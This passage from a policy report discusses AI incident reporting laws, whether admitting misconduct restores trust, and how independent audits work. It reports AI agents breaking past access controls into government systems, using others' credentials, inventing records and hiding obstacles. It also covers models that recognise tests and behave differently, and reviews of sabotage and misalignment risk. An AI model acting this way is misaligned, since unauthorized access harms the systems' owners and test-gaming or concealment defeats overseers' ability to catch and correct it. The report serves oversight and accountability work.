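| New York's RAISE Act, had it been in force | Probably not | August 15 |
| US federal law | Not under any general AI law | None |
| Australian law at the time | OpenAI treated notice as its own choice | None |
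| The promised Australian law | Probably | Undecided; August 15 under a 72-hour rule |

SB 53's exclusion for tests would not have helped OpenAI, because OpenAI had asked the agent for spending figures and was not trying to provoke deception. But the agent got around the portal's access controls, and there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. Retrieving aggregate statistics is also far less serious than causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The incident therefore seems to fail at least two of the clause's requirements.

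The case for a duty to report is a little stronger in Europe because the code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. However, OpenAI never intended to release the model, the damage was limited and the victim was outside the EU. A valid European report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and a Californian one to the state's emergency office. None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia, which owned the vulnerable website.

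This is a serious gap, because the victim of a break-in needs the information most urgently. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to share reports with allied governments and vulnerable companies. A simpler rule would require the developer to notify the victim directly. Washington State's attorney general has recommended a similar rule for individuals, under which organisations using AI would notify residents if an agent accesses their personal information without authorisation (Riley, 2026, *Wash. AG Proposes Notice Rule On AI Personal Data Access*). That rule wouldn't have covered the Medicare breach, which by OpenAI's account involved no patient records.

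A 72-hour deadline for notifying the victim would have brought the first warning at least 26 days earlier. But the breach could still have gone unreported for more than eight weeks, because OpenAI took almost that long to record it. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives the company no incentive to look for incidents, and may even discourage it from looking.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome laws requiring them to report AI breaches, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both acknowledged that reporting was still voluntary. Their support makes a law more likely, but they could still lobby for a narrow definition of what they must report.

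### Failing to prevent harm

Computer crime laws generally punish a person who knowingly or intentionally gains unauthorised access. An AI agent isn't a legal person, and OpenAI maintains it never authorised the Medicare intrusion. The Australian Federal Police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

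Australia is considering an offence that would make a company's intentions less important. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the aim was to stop anyone from arguing that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Prosecutors would have to show that the company was responsible for developing a model, that the model engaged in harmful conduct, and that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

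Such offences already exist for other kinds of wrongdoing. Since September 2024, an Australian company has been liable if an employee or agent bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Britain's equivalent, in force since 2011, has led to few convictions but some very large settlements, including one with Airbus in 2020. The threat of liability gives companies a reason to write and enforce internal rules, though it is hard to know how many bribes those rules have prevented.

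Unlike bribery, "harmful conduct" by an AI model has no settled legal meaning, and could cover anything from hacking a hospital to giving flattering advice. There is also no settled standard of reasonable care for developers. In the Medicare case, prosecutors could point out that OpenAI gave an experimental agent live internet access without the full safeguards of its products. The defence could reply that the company had set a harmless research task and that the damage was slight. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the breach would have violated the proposed laws. A new criminal offence would not normally apply to past conduct anyway.

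The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, arguing that the companies are too rich for fines to matter. That is a good argument when the maximum fine is $1 million, but it is weaker when the maximum is 3% of turnover. Personal liability would get executives' attention, but it could also make employees reluctant to write down what they know.

People harmed by AI can also sue for compensation. New EU product liability rules apply to products sold from December 9, 2026 and expressly cover software. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume its product was defective if it refuses. This helps when the company holds the records, a difficulty that UnitedHealth's policyholders and the families in the Tesla case faced. But the rules cover only injury, damaged property and lost data, so an investor whose robo-adviser favoured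 expensive funds would have to rely on financial law.

### Objections to mandatory reporting

Developers reasonably complain about vague thresholds, since a company can't comply reliably if it doesn't know what counts. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version lets the state's financial regulator write more detailed rules.

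But a more careful definition of deception wouldn't remove the vagueness, because a company often can't know whether a model deceived it, or whether an event indicates catastrophic risk, until somebody has investigated. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law therefore makes reporting depend on information that the reports should produce. They would base the duty to report on whether an event was unexpected, revealed advanced capabilities in a dangerous field, or exposed a failure of safety or security. An even clearer trigger would be that an agent, without permission, entered or changed a real system outside the company or sent it false information. Investigators could check this against logs without deciding what the model intended.

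A broad rule could also overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts flagged 9.2 million for review but found only four severe incidents. A rule limited to incidents involving real outside systems would have captured those four, along with milder ones such as the false murder tip. For less serious incidents, Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies combine them in periodic, anonymised reports, though a summary can hide an unusual case that a regulator would have wanted to see.

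The burden of writing reports is a weak objection to the current American laws. According to IRMI, a New York report must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. California requires the same four things. An employee who already knew the facts could write such a report in an afternoon. Searching for incidents takes far more work, as does answering several authorities with different deadlines. California's emergency office can reduce the duplication by accepting compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead. However, such short reports contain too little to explain why an agent misbehaved or whether it might do so again.

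Self-incrimination is a more serious problem. In the United States and Australia, the right not to incriminate oneself belongs to people, not companies, so legislators can compel a developer to report its own misconduct. But a company that expects to be prosecuted may describe the incident as narrowly as possible or avoid looking for others. A failure-to-prevent offence would increase this temptation.

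The Australian committee proposes barring regulators from using compulsory disclosures about unauthorised activity to impose penalties. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish the company using other evidence. This is a reasonable compromise if investigators can get the logs themselves, but if the company holds all the evidence, the protection could amount to immunity. To guard against this, the law could withdraw the protection from companies that report late or leave out important facts, as Cruise did after its car dragged a pedestrian.

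### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the other airline's crew never received the warning.

The US Federal Aviation Administration responded by inviting pilots to report such near misses. Pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA has received the reports instead. Its analysts remove identifying details, look for hazards that need urgent attention, and publish what they learn. They receive roughly 100,000 reports a year, which suggests that a large volume of minor reports is manageable with enough staff to sort them.

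Pilots also have an incentive to report honest mistakes. If they report a violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence for it. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and it isn't available to anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

Some of this would transfer to AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and examines how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together. Hennis notes that the EU's code of practice already directs signatories to consider near misses when they assess risks, although the AI Act itself never mentions near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, have proposed a reporting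 framework under which participants would disclose certain mishaps involving agents and preserve detailed records. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports.

Reports would be much harder to keep anonymous in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies that train the most powerful models, so competitors could often guess which company a report described. AI developers would also have less incentive to report near misses, because doing so mostly protects others and risks embarrassment, whereas a pilot who reports a confusing approach may be protecting their own life. Individual employees may therefore be better sources than companies, if the law protects them from dismissal.

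Like the posts on X that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, confidential reports can reveal new hazards but can't show how often they occur.

Aviation combines confidential reports with mandatory ones. US airlines must immediately notify accident investigators of any accident and certain serious incidents, and flight recorders preserve the evidence. Under similar rules for AI, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach at once, because its agent got into a system it had no permission to enter. The failed attempts to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare could have gone to the confidential channel as a near miss.

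## Does admitting misbehaviour restore trust or reduce it?

An apology for an honest mistake usually restores some of the lost trust, but seldom all of it. Admitting deliberate misconduct is riskier, and in several experiments people put more trust in those who denied it. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on a developer admitting self-serving behaviour by its AI system.

Organisations can disclose that they use AI, explain how a system works and how they tested it, or admit that it misbehaved. Evidence about one kind of disclosure doesn't apply to the others. A customer who dislikes learning that AI wrote a bank's letters may still respect the bank for admitting that the AI gave bad advice.

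### Disclosing that AI is in use

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in every one people had less trust in somebody who disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor graded with AI. Investors' trust in firms fell by 18% when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Trust still fell when the disclosure added that a person had checked the output, or that AI had only done the proofreading.

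Trust fell furthest when somebody else revealed the use of AI, for instance after running a detector. People who use AI therefore choose between a certain, smaller loss of trust if they disclose it and a larger loss if they hide it and are caught.

Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, attribute the loss of trust to doubts about whether the work is legitimate. People saw the use of AI as a departure from normal practice and as a sign of less commitment and authenticity. These complaints are about a person who should have done the work themselves and have little to do with an agent that breaks into a website, so the 16% to 20% falls can't be used to predict how much admitting to a break-in would reduce trust.

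Disclosing AI use doesn't always reduce trust either. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites similar results for news, but mixed ones for advertising. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that only some disclosures reduced news readers' trust. In an experiment described in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), people who read research abstracts without a disclosure speculated about whether AI had written them. A disclosure ended the speculation and made the abstracts seem more trustworthy. Openness may therefore help when people already suspect AI is involved.

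### Explaining how a system works

A public agency can open its algorithm to inspection or explain a decision to the person affected. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, compared the two in scenarios about a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. Explanation raised trust more than access did, though the effects varied between the scenarios. According to FORRT's catalogue of replications, Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025 and again found that explanation raised trust, but they found that access also affected it.

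Public registers of algorithms mainly give people access to information. The Dutch government opened a national register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. Britain introduced a standard form for recording algorithms in 2021 and made it compulsory for central government departments in 2024. By January 2025, only 33 records had been published, according to a parliamentary committee. With so few records, a citizen who finds nothing about an agency can't tell whether it uses no algorithms or hasn't reported them.

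No study appears to have measured whether either register changed public trust, and few people are likely to consult one before applying for a benefit. An entry usually describes a system's purpose, its data and the role of staff. To reveal self-serving behaviour, it would also need to state what the system is scored on. A claimant who knew that a benefits assistant earned points for closing cases would have good reason to question a sudden closure.

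Explanations can also lead people to trust a system more than it deserves. In experiments on police software, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) found that explanations of any kind increased citizens' trust (*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*). They suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain rather than to what the explanation says. *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* found that just believing an explanation was available gave people a false sense of understanding, which could lead them to rely on an algorithm without good reason. An agency could therefore gain trust by publishing an explanation even if few people read it.

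### Apology and denial

The best-known experiments on admitting wrongdoing involve a job applicant rather than a machine. Kim and colleagues asked 200 students to imagine hiring a tax accountant and showed them a video of her interview. The recruiter had heard that the applicant had once filed a return understating a client's income. Some students heard that she hadn't known the rules, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

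Apologising generally restored trust better than denial when the accusation was ignorance, but denial worked better when the accusation was dishonesty. People infer far more from one dishonest act than from one poor performance, so admitting dishonesty damages trust more and a promise to improve is less believable.

In a second experiment, 444 students also learned whether an official investigation had found the applicant guilty or innocent. Denial worked well if she was then found innocent, while proof of guilt generally did more damage after a denial than after an apology. But when she was guilty of deliberate misconduct, lying about it made almost no difference on most measures, including how honest she seemed. Kim and colleagues call this pattern irrational and suggest that managers should reward honesty more.

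Neither apology nor denial fully restored trust. The participants were students judging a stranger in a short video, so the results may not apply to a company that people have used for years. However, Fuoli found in *Denial outperforms apology* that denial also repaired trust in an organisation better than apology did, despite strong evidence of guilt.

### Why companies call misconduct a mistake

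In both versions of the accusation, the applicant had filed the same faulty tax return, but for different reasons. An accused person who can influence how others see the reason therefore does best to present the misconduct as ignorance and then apologise.

AI companies have unusually wide scope to choose how they explain misbehaviour, because a system's reasons are hard to establish and the company holds most of the evidence. If an agent invents financial data, its developer can call this a glitch or report that training rewarded the agent for appearing to finish the task. Both descriptions may be partly true. A company can also say it delayed reporting an incident to get the facts right, when part of the reason was reluctance to publish them.

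The explanation also determines the remedy, so a company that misdescribes the problem may gain trust while leaving its customers exposed to it.

The same incentive exists when a machine misbehaves. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which blaming a robot's failure on external factors repaired trust best, and attributing it to a lack of integrity repaired it least.

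### Apologies from machines

*I Don’t Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) tried Kim and colleagues' design with a robot. Each of 82 people played a shooting game against the robot, which promised not to freeze their spaceship and then froze it. The robot either exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button or celebrated. After the round, it either apologised or denied freezing the ship. Players could soon freeze the robot's ship in return, although another option would usually earn them more points. The table gives the share who took revenge.

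| What the robot said when it broke its promise | Robot apologised | Robot denied it |
|---|---|---|
| It had pressed the wrong button | 14% | 29% |
| It was pleased | 30% | 60% |

Denying a deliberate breach provoked the most retaliation, whereas denial had helped the job applicant. One likely reason is that the players had just watched the robot freeze them, while the students had only heard an accusation. If so, denial is riskier for an AI company when outsiders have logs of what its system did. But each group had only about 20 people, and the anger faded in later rounds, when players treated the two kinds of breach much alike. In a questionnaire after the game, players gave slightly higher trust ratings to the robot that denied a deliberate breach than to the one that apologised for it, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

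Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, tested how far trust recovers after an honest error. They asked 512 people in China to imagine getting advice about fish oil from an AI doctor. Average trust began at 5.35 on a seven-point scale, fell to 3.19 when the advice conflicted with what participants knew, and rose to 3.88 after the AI doctor responded to the error, regaining about a third of the loss. Because all participants saw some attempt at repair, the experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without one.

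The AI doctor scored slightly higher when it blamed itself (3.99) than when it blamed the user for giving too little information (3.77). The difference disappeared when the screen showed a human-like picture. *AI Apology* (2024), a research review, also found that accepting responsibility generally repairs trust better than shifting it to users. This is compatible with the navigation experiment, because blaming circumstances doesn't insult the person who suffered the failure.

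An apology from the machine may not be enough, because people who hold the company responsible are likely to want an answer from the company. *Users taking the blame?* describes experiments on service robots in which a failure raised people's average rating of the company's responsibility from 4.61 to 5.66 but had no clear effect on their rating of the robot's.

### Hospitals that admit errors

Some American hospitals have for years run communication-and-resolution programmes, in which staff tell harmed patients what went wrong, apologise and offer compensation where appropriate, without waiting for a lawsuit. Hospitals feared that this would invite more claims.

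The feared surge in lawsuits after hospitals admit harm has not appeared. In a Massachusetts programme, only 5% of 989 harmful events reviewed between 2013 and 2015 led to claims or lawsuits, according to Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology*. The programme's median payment was $75,000, compared with about $225,000 for patients nationwide who won malpractice lawsuits, though patients who sue and win may have worse injuries.

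Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs*, compared trends before and after hospitals began these programmes. Trends in new claims and legal costs improved at some hospitals, and liability did not worsen at any. But LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023), in *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims*, reported three serious flaws in the statistics, which makes the finding less secure.

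Since 2002, Pennsylvania has required hospitals to disclose serious errors. *Breaking the Silence* cites research there showing that the number of claims per 1,000 admissions did not change, but claims that followed a disclosure settled for much more. Disclosing the error may have strengthened patients' cases, or hospitals may have been more likely to disclose the worst injuries.

These figures measure lawsuits, and a patient can lose trust in a hospital without suing it. *The views and experiences of patients and health‐care professionals*, a review of interview research, argues that disclosure maintains trust and that silence can lead to more litigation. The comparison with AI is also limited because most medical errors are failures of competence, for which apology works best. Patients in these programmes get a personal explanation and sometimes money, while most people learn of an AI incident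 from the news.

Hospitals have also found it hard to make candour routine. Benjamin and Gallagher write in a March 2026 editorial, *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, that 25 years of effort have not made disclosure reliable, partly because people play down their errors and hope the matter will pass.

### The disclosures of 2026

No controlled study appears to have examined how the public responded to the 2026 AI disclosures. The experiments can suggest how those disclosures might have affected trust, but not by how much.

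OpenAI told Australia about a month after finding that its agent had broken into the Medicare statistics portal, and the public first heard of it from the Prime Minister. To most Australians, it looked as though the government had caught OpenAI, even though OpenAI had reported the breach itself. If people react to hidden misconduct as they do to hidden use of AI, this damaged trust more than a public admission by OpenAI would have. Waiting for a complete account makes sense only if nobody else is likely to publish first and the victim doesn't need the warning.

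Disclosures differ in who receives them. Hospitals tell the injured patient. OpenAI wrote to a mailbox for security tips, and Anthropic told the agencies affected by its models but did not publicly name most of them. Telling victims first protects them, but it earns the company little public credit if residents never hear about it. None of these experiments compares telling the victim first with telling everyone at once.

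TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the 'best'* criticised the company's notice for its informality. Kim and colleagues define an apology as a statement that accepts responsibility and expresses regret, and a friendly note about a vulnerability does neither. OpenAI's public apology of September 29 did both, but it came five days after the news broke, when denial was no longer realistic, so readers had less reason to take it as a sign of good character.

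Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity than words alone. Sebo and colleagues cite earlier research in which apologies worked better when they came with larger amends. OpenAI offered money for cyber defence and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its safety tests, according to The Straits Times. The cancellation was not part of the apology, but a company that cared only about appearances would have been less likely to give up a product.

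Anthropic first described its models' break-ins as mainly an operational failure, and a month later added failures in the models themselves. Apologies work best for operational failures, so publishing the revision was against the company's immediate interest, which is some evidence of honesty. But Kim and colleagues found that people lost trust when a response conflicted with later evidence, even if the evidence cleared the accused. A company can limit this loss of trust by stating at the outset what it doesn't yet know, as Anthropic did when it warned that its view of the false murder tip in Philadelphia might change.

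Researchers could test all four by presenting participants with the same break-in and randomly varying the delay, who announced it, the wording, and whether the company later corrected itself. They should also ask participants to use the company's product for a task with real money at stake, because revenge in the robot game did not match answers on the questionnaire.

### Are candid companies punished?

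A company deciding whether to admit an incident has to guess whether anyone else will find out. Suppose that, on an invented 100-point scale, public trust would fall by 20 points if the company admitted the incident and by 50 if someone else exposed it. If the chance of exposure is *p*, staying silent lowers trust by 50 × *p* points on average. Admitting the incident is therefore better for the company's reputation only if *p* is above 20/50, or 40%. At a 10% chance of exposure, silence lowers trust by an average of 5 points, compared with 20 for an admission.

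Services Australia had not noticed the Medicare breach, and OpenAI found it only by searching its own past records. If only reputation mattered, a company in that position would often do better to keep quiet. At a 10% chance of exposure, being exposed would have to lower trust by 200 points before disclosure became the better choice, which is more than the company has to lose. The added incentive to disclose would have to come from fines, better detection or employees willing to speak out.

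There are signs that admitting misbehaviour attracts punishment. The US Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that had disclosed serious break-ins that summer. The incidents themselves may have justified the subpoenas. But a developer that never searched its records would have had nothing to disclose, and outsiders could easily mistake its silence for a better safety record.

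Silence protects a company only while the incident is secret. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found that refusing to comment on a known accusation was a poor response to violations of both competence and integrity, because it neither denied guilt nor promised improvement. Cruise lost its California permit after regulators discovered that it had left out details about its car dragging a pedestrian. Silent companies can also lose trust because of other companies' incidents, since people who read about one AI system's misconduct tend to think worse of others.

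The usual response is to require every company to report its incidents. If two developers each have ten incidents, and one admits to nine while the other admits to one, the more candid developer looks nine times worse. If both had to report all ten, they would look equally bad.

Requiring every developer to admit misbehaviour removes the disadvantage relative to competitors, but not necessarily the loss of trust. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, according to Verdict's account, people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less even when disclosure was compulsory. Nobody knows whether the same holds for admitting misconduct. Some loss of trust would also be justified, because ten break-ins by a developer's agents are a good reason to be more careful with them.

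The duty would also have to cover looking for incidents. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents, and one searches thoroughly and finds all ten while the other barely searches and finds two. Both can report everything they know, and the careful developer still looks five times worse. If each developer had to publish how many runs it searched and by what method, readers could see that the second found fewer incidents because it searched less.

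## Can independent audits detect self-serving behaviour?

Independent audits can detect self-serving behaviour if the auditors see how a system performs in tests, how it behaves in real use and what its developer rewards. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began placing outside evaluators inside their companies, but both still choose the evaluators and can remove material from the published findings. A field experiment on pollution audits in India suggests that such control matters a great deal, because auditors reported far more honestly when the companies they inspected neither chose nor paid them.

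### What an auditor can examine

The benefits assistant described earlier is scored on the cases it closes. An auditor could give it prepared cases, trace what happened to real claimants, read the rule used to score it, or ask what the agency did when people complained.

| Evidence | Self-serving behaviour it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs in tests | Sycophancy, false reports of success, advice that follows the operator's fees | Conduct that appears only when the system doesn't recognise a test |
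| Records of real use | Closed cases that claimants reopen, refunds that no database contains | Rare conduct, and harm that leaves no trace |
| Training data, scoring rules and instructions | Rewards for closures, clicks or revenue instead of good service | Bad habits that develop under a sensible-looking reward |
| The company's own procedures | Unreported incidents, ignored warnings, misleading statements | Failures the company hasn't noticed |

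Tests are the easiest evidence to collect and repeat. *How we measure alignment* describes fixed sets of tasks that OpenAI runs on successive models, including some that check whether an agent hides an obstacle that stopped it from finishing. OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors. To provoke misbehaviour, they adapt a task after each attempt. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

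A test result is useful only if the system behaves similarly outside the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the tests and turned on full emissions controls only then. Suppose an AI system cheats in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of an auditor's 1,000 tests, it will cheat in about ten of the other 200, and the auditor will measure a rate of 1%. If it recognises 99%, the auditor will most likely find no cheating at all. Running more tests of the same kind would reveal a few cases, but the measured rate would still be about 0.05%, a hundredth of the true rate.

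OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Volkswagen's cars did the opposite, performing better in emissions tests than on the road. Models that scored better in OpenAI's tests still tended to behave better in real use. So a test may rank two models correctly but misjudge how often each one misbehaves, and an auditor can't assume that the error always makes a system look better than it is.

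The test may also measure the wrong thing. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would score well on a test that counted refusals, but it would fail people who need help. An auditor who accepts the company's measure can miss this failure, just as conventional checks would have cleared the hospital software that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs.

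Auditors can avoid artificial tests by reading records of real use, but rare behaviour is hard to find in them. If an auditor reads 1,000 randomly chosen cases and finds nothing wrong, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). For an assistant that handles a million cases a year, that could mean up to about 3,000 bad cases. Reading more cases without finding any misconduct lowers this limit, but the auditor still needs a way to recognise misconduct in each case, such as calling the claimant.

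Access is another obstacle. Even Anthropic's most trusted outside evaluator can't see customer data, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. There are good privacy reasons for this, but it means that someone would have to audit the bank or the hospital, not just the developer, to establish how a bank's adviser or a hospital's chatbot treats people.

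An auditor can examine a system's scoring rules and instructions for bad incentives before any misconduct occurs. For example, an auditor who sees a robo-adviser's fees knows which recommendations to check. But a bad incentive doesn't prove that the system acted on it, so the auditor still needs outputs or records.

Procedures matter most when the company's conduct is in doubt. No test of a Cruise car could have revealed how many employees knew about the dragged pedestrian before the company met officials. Even an honest company may not know about its own failures. Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in a safety filter relevant to chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

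### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe as very low. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment to "low".

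Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating by arguing that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely to run through all of a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment. It also lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

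On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

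The reason for agreement matters, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous aim, a 1% chance that such a model could carry it out, and a 50% chance that safeguards would then fail to stop it. The risk is 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.1%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to carry out such an aim and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 5%. Agreement based on limited capabilities is therefore weak evidence about the next model, whereas agreement based on good evidence of alignment might last longer.

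The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for outside review, because people who read only the public report would have been too reassured, however carefully they read it.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review was about catastrophic harm. A model that flatters patients or closes unresolved cases could pass such a review, because neither habit is likely to cause a catastrophe.

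Other METR reviews have had visible effects and have done more than endorse Anthropic's account. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research, and expected the company to revise the public version. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but judged it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

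Preparing for an outside review can expose problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff came across the transcripts of the fourth break-in while gathering material for METR.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised closer access after the break-ins of summer 2026. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with four assessors.

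The terms in the table come from Reuters, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute |
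| SecureBio at Anthropic | The risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly subvert their developers' controls; six people for four months | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR publishes; OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays |
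| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking; six weeks | Transluce publishes, but not results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

Both companies, then, can redact. But a redaction does less damage if the evaluator can discuss it, because readers at least learn where the gap is. Apollo Research may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Readers can still lose a lot of information. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" from METR's November work and that this made it harder for others to check. He defended the redactions as necessary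 to avoid giving others a roadmap for going faster.

OpenAI's Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but the November terms fall well short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Staff whom OpenAI has not approved can contact Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

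These limits matter more for some kinds of self-serving behaviour than for others. Apollo and METR can look for reward hacking in training records without reading anybody's messages. But to find out whether managers ignored a warning, an assessor needs the messages or an employee willing to talk. Apollo can publish an employee's account of an incident only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which should discourage unreasonable refusals, but the public wouldn't learn what the employee had described.

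Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute, and denied that it fired them for raising safety concerns. Whichever account is true, their former colleagues now have a reason to be careful around outside evaluators.

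thezvi welcomes the pilots but points out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is a serious omission when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued the company and described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An assessor with access to incident records could help establish whether that description is fair.

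Even generous access is of limited use if auditors don't have time to examine the material. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site for the Hugging Face investigation. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. The agents were often wrong or left out important details. If the agents share a fault with the system under review, they may also fail to detect it.

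### Who chooses the auditor

The evaluators' independence is also disputed. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

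METR's criticisms of Anthropic are evidence that METR doesn't simply protect its friends. Few people outside the industry have the necessary expertise, so some social ties are hard to avoid. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because a company that dislikes a finding can decline to renew the arrangement, and the evaluator knows this while writing. An experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, shows how strong such pressure can be.

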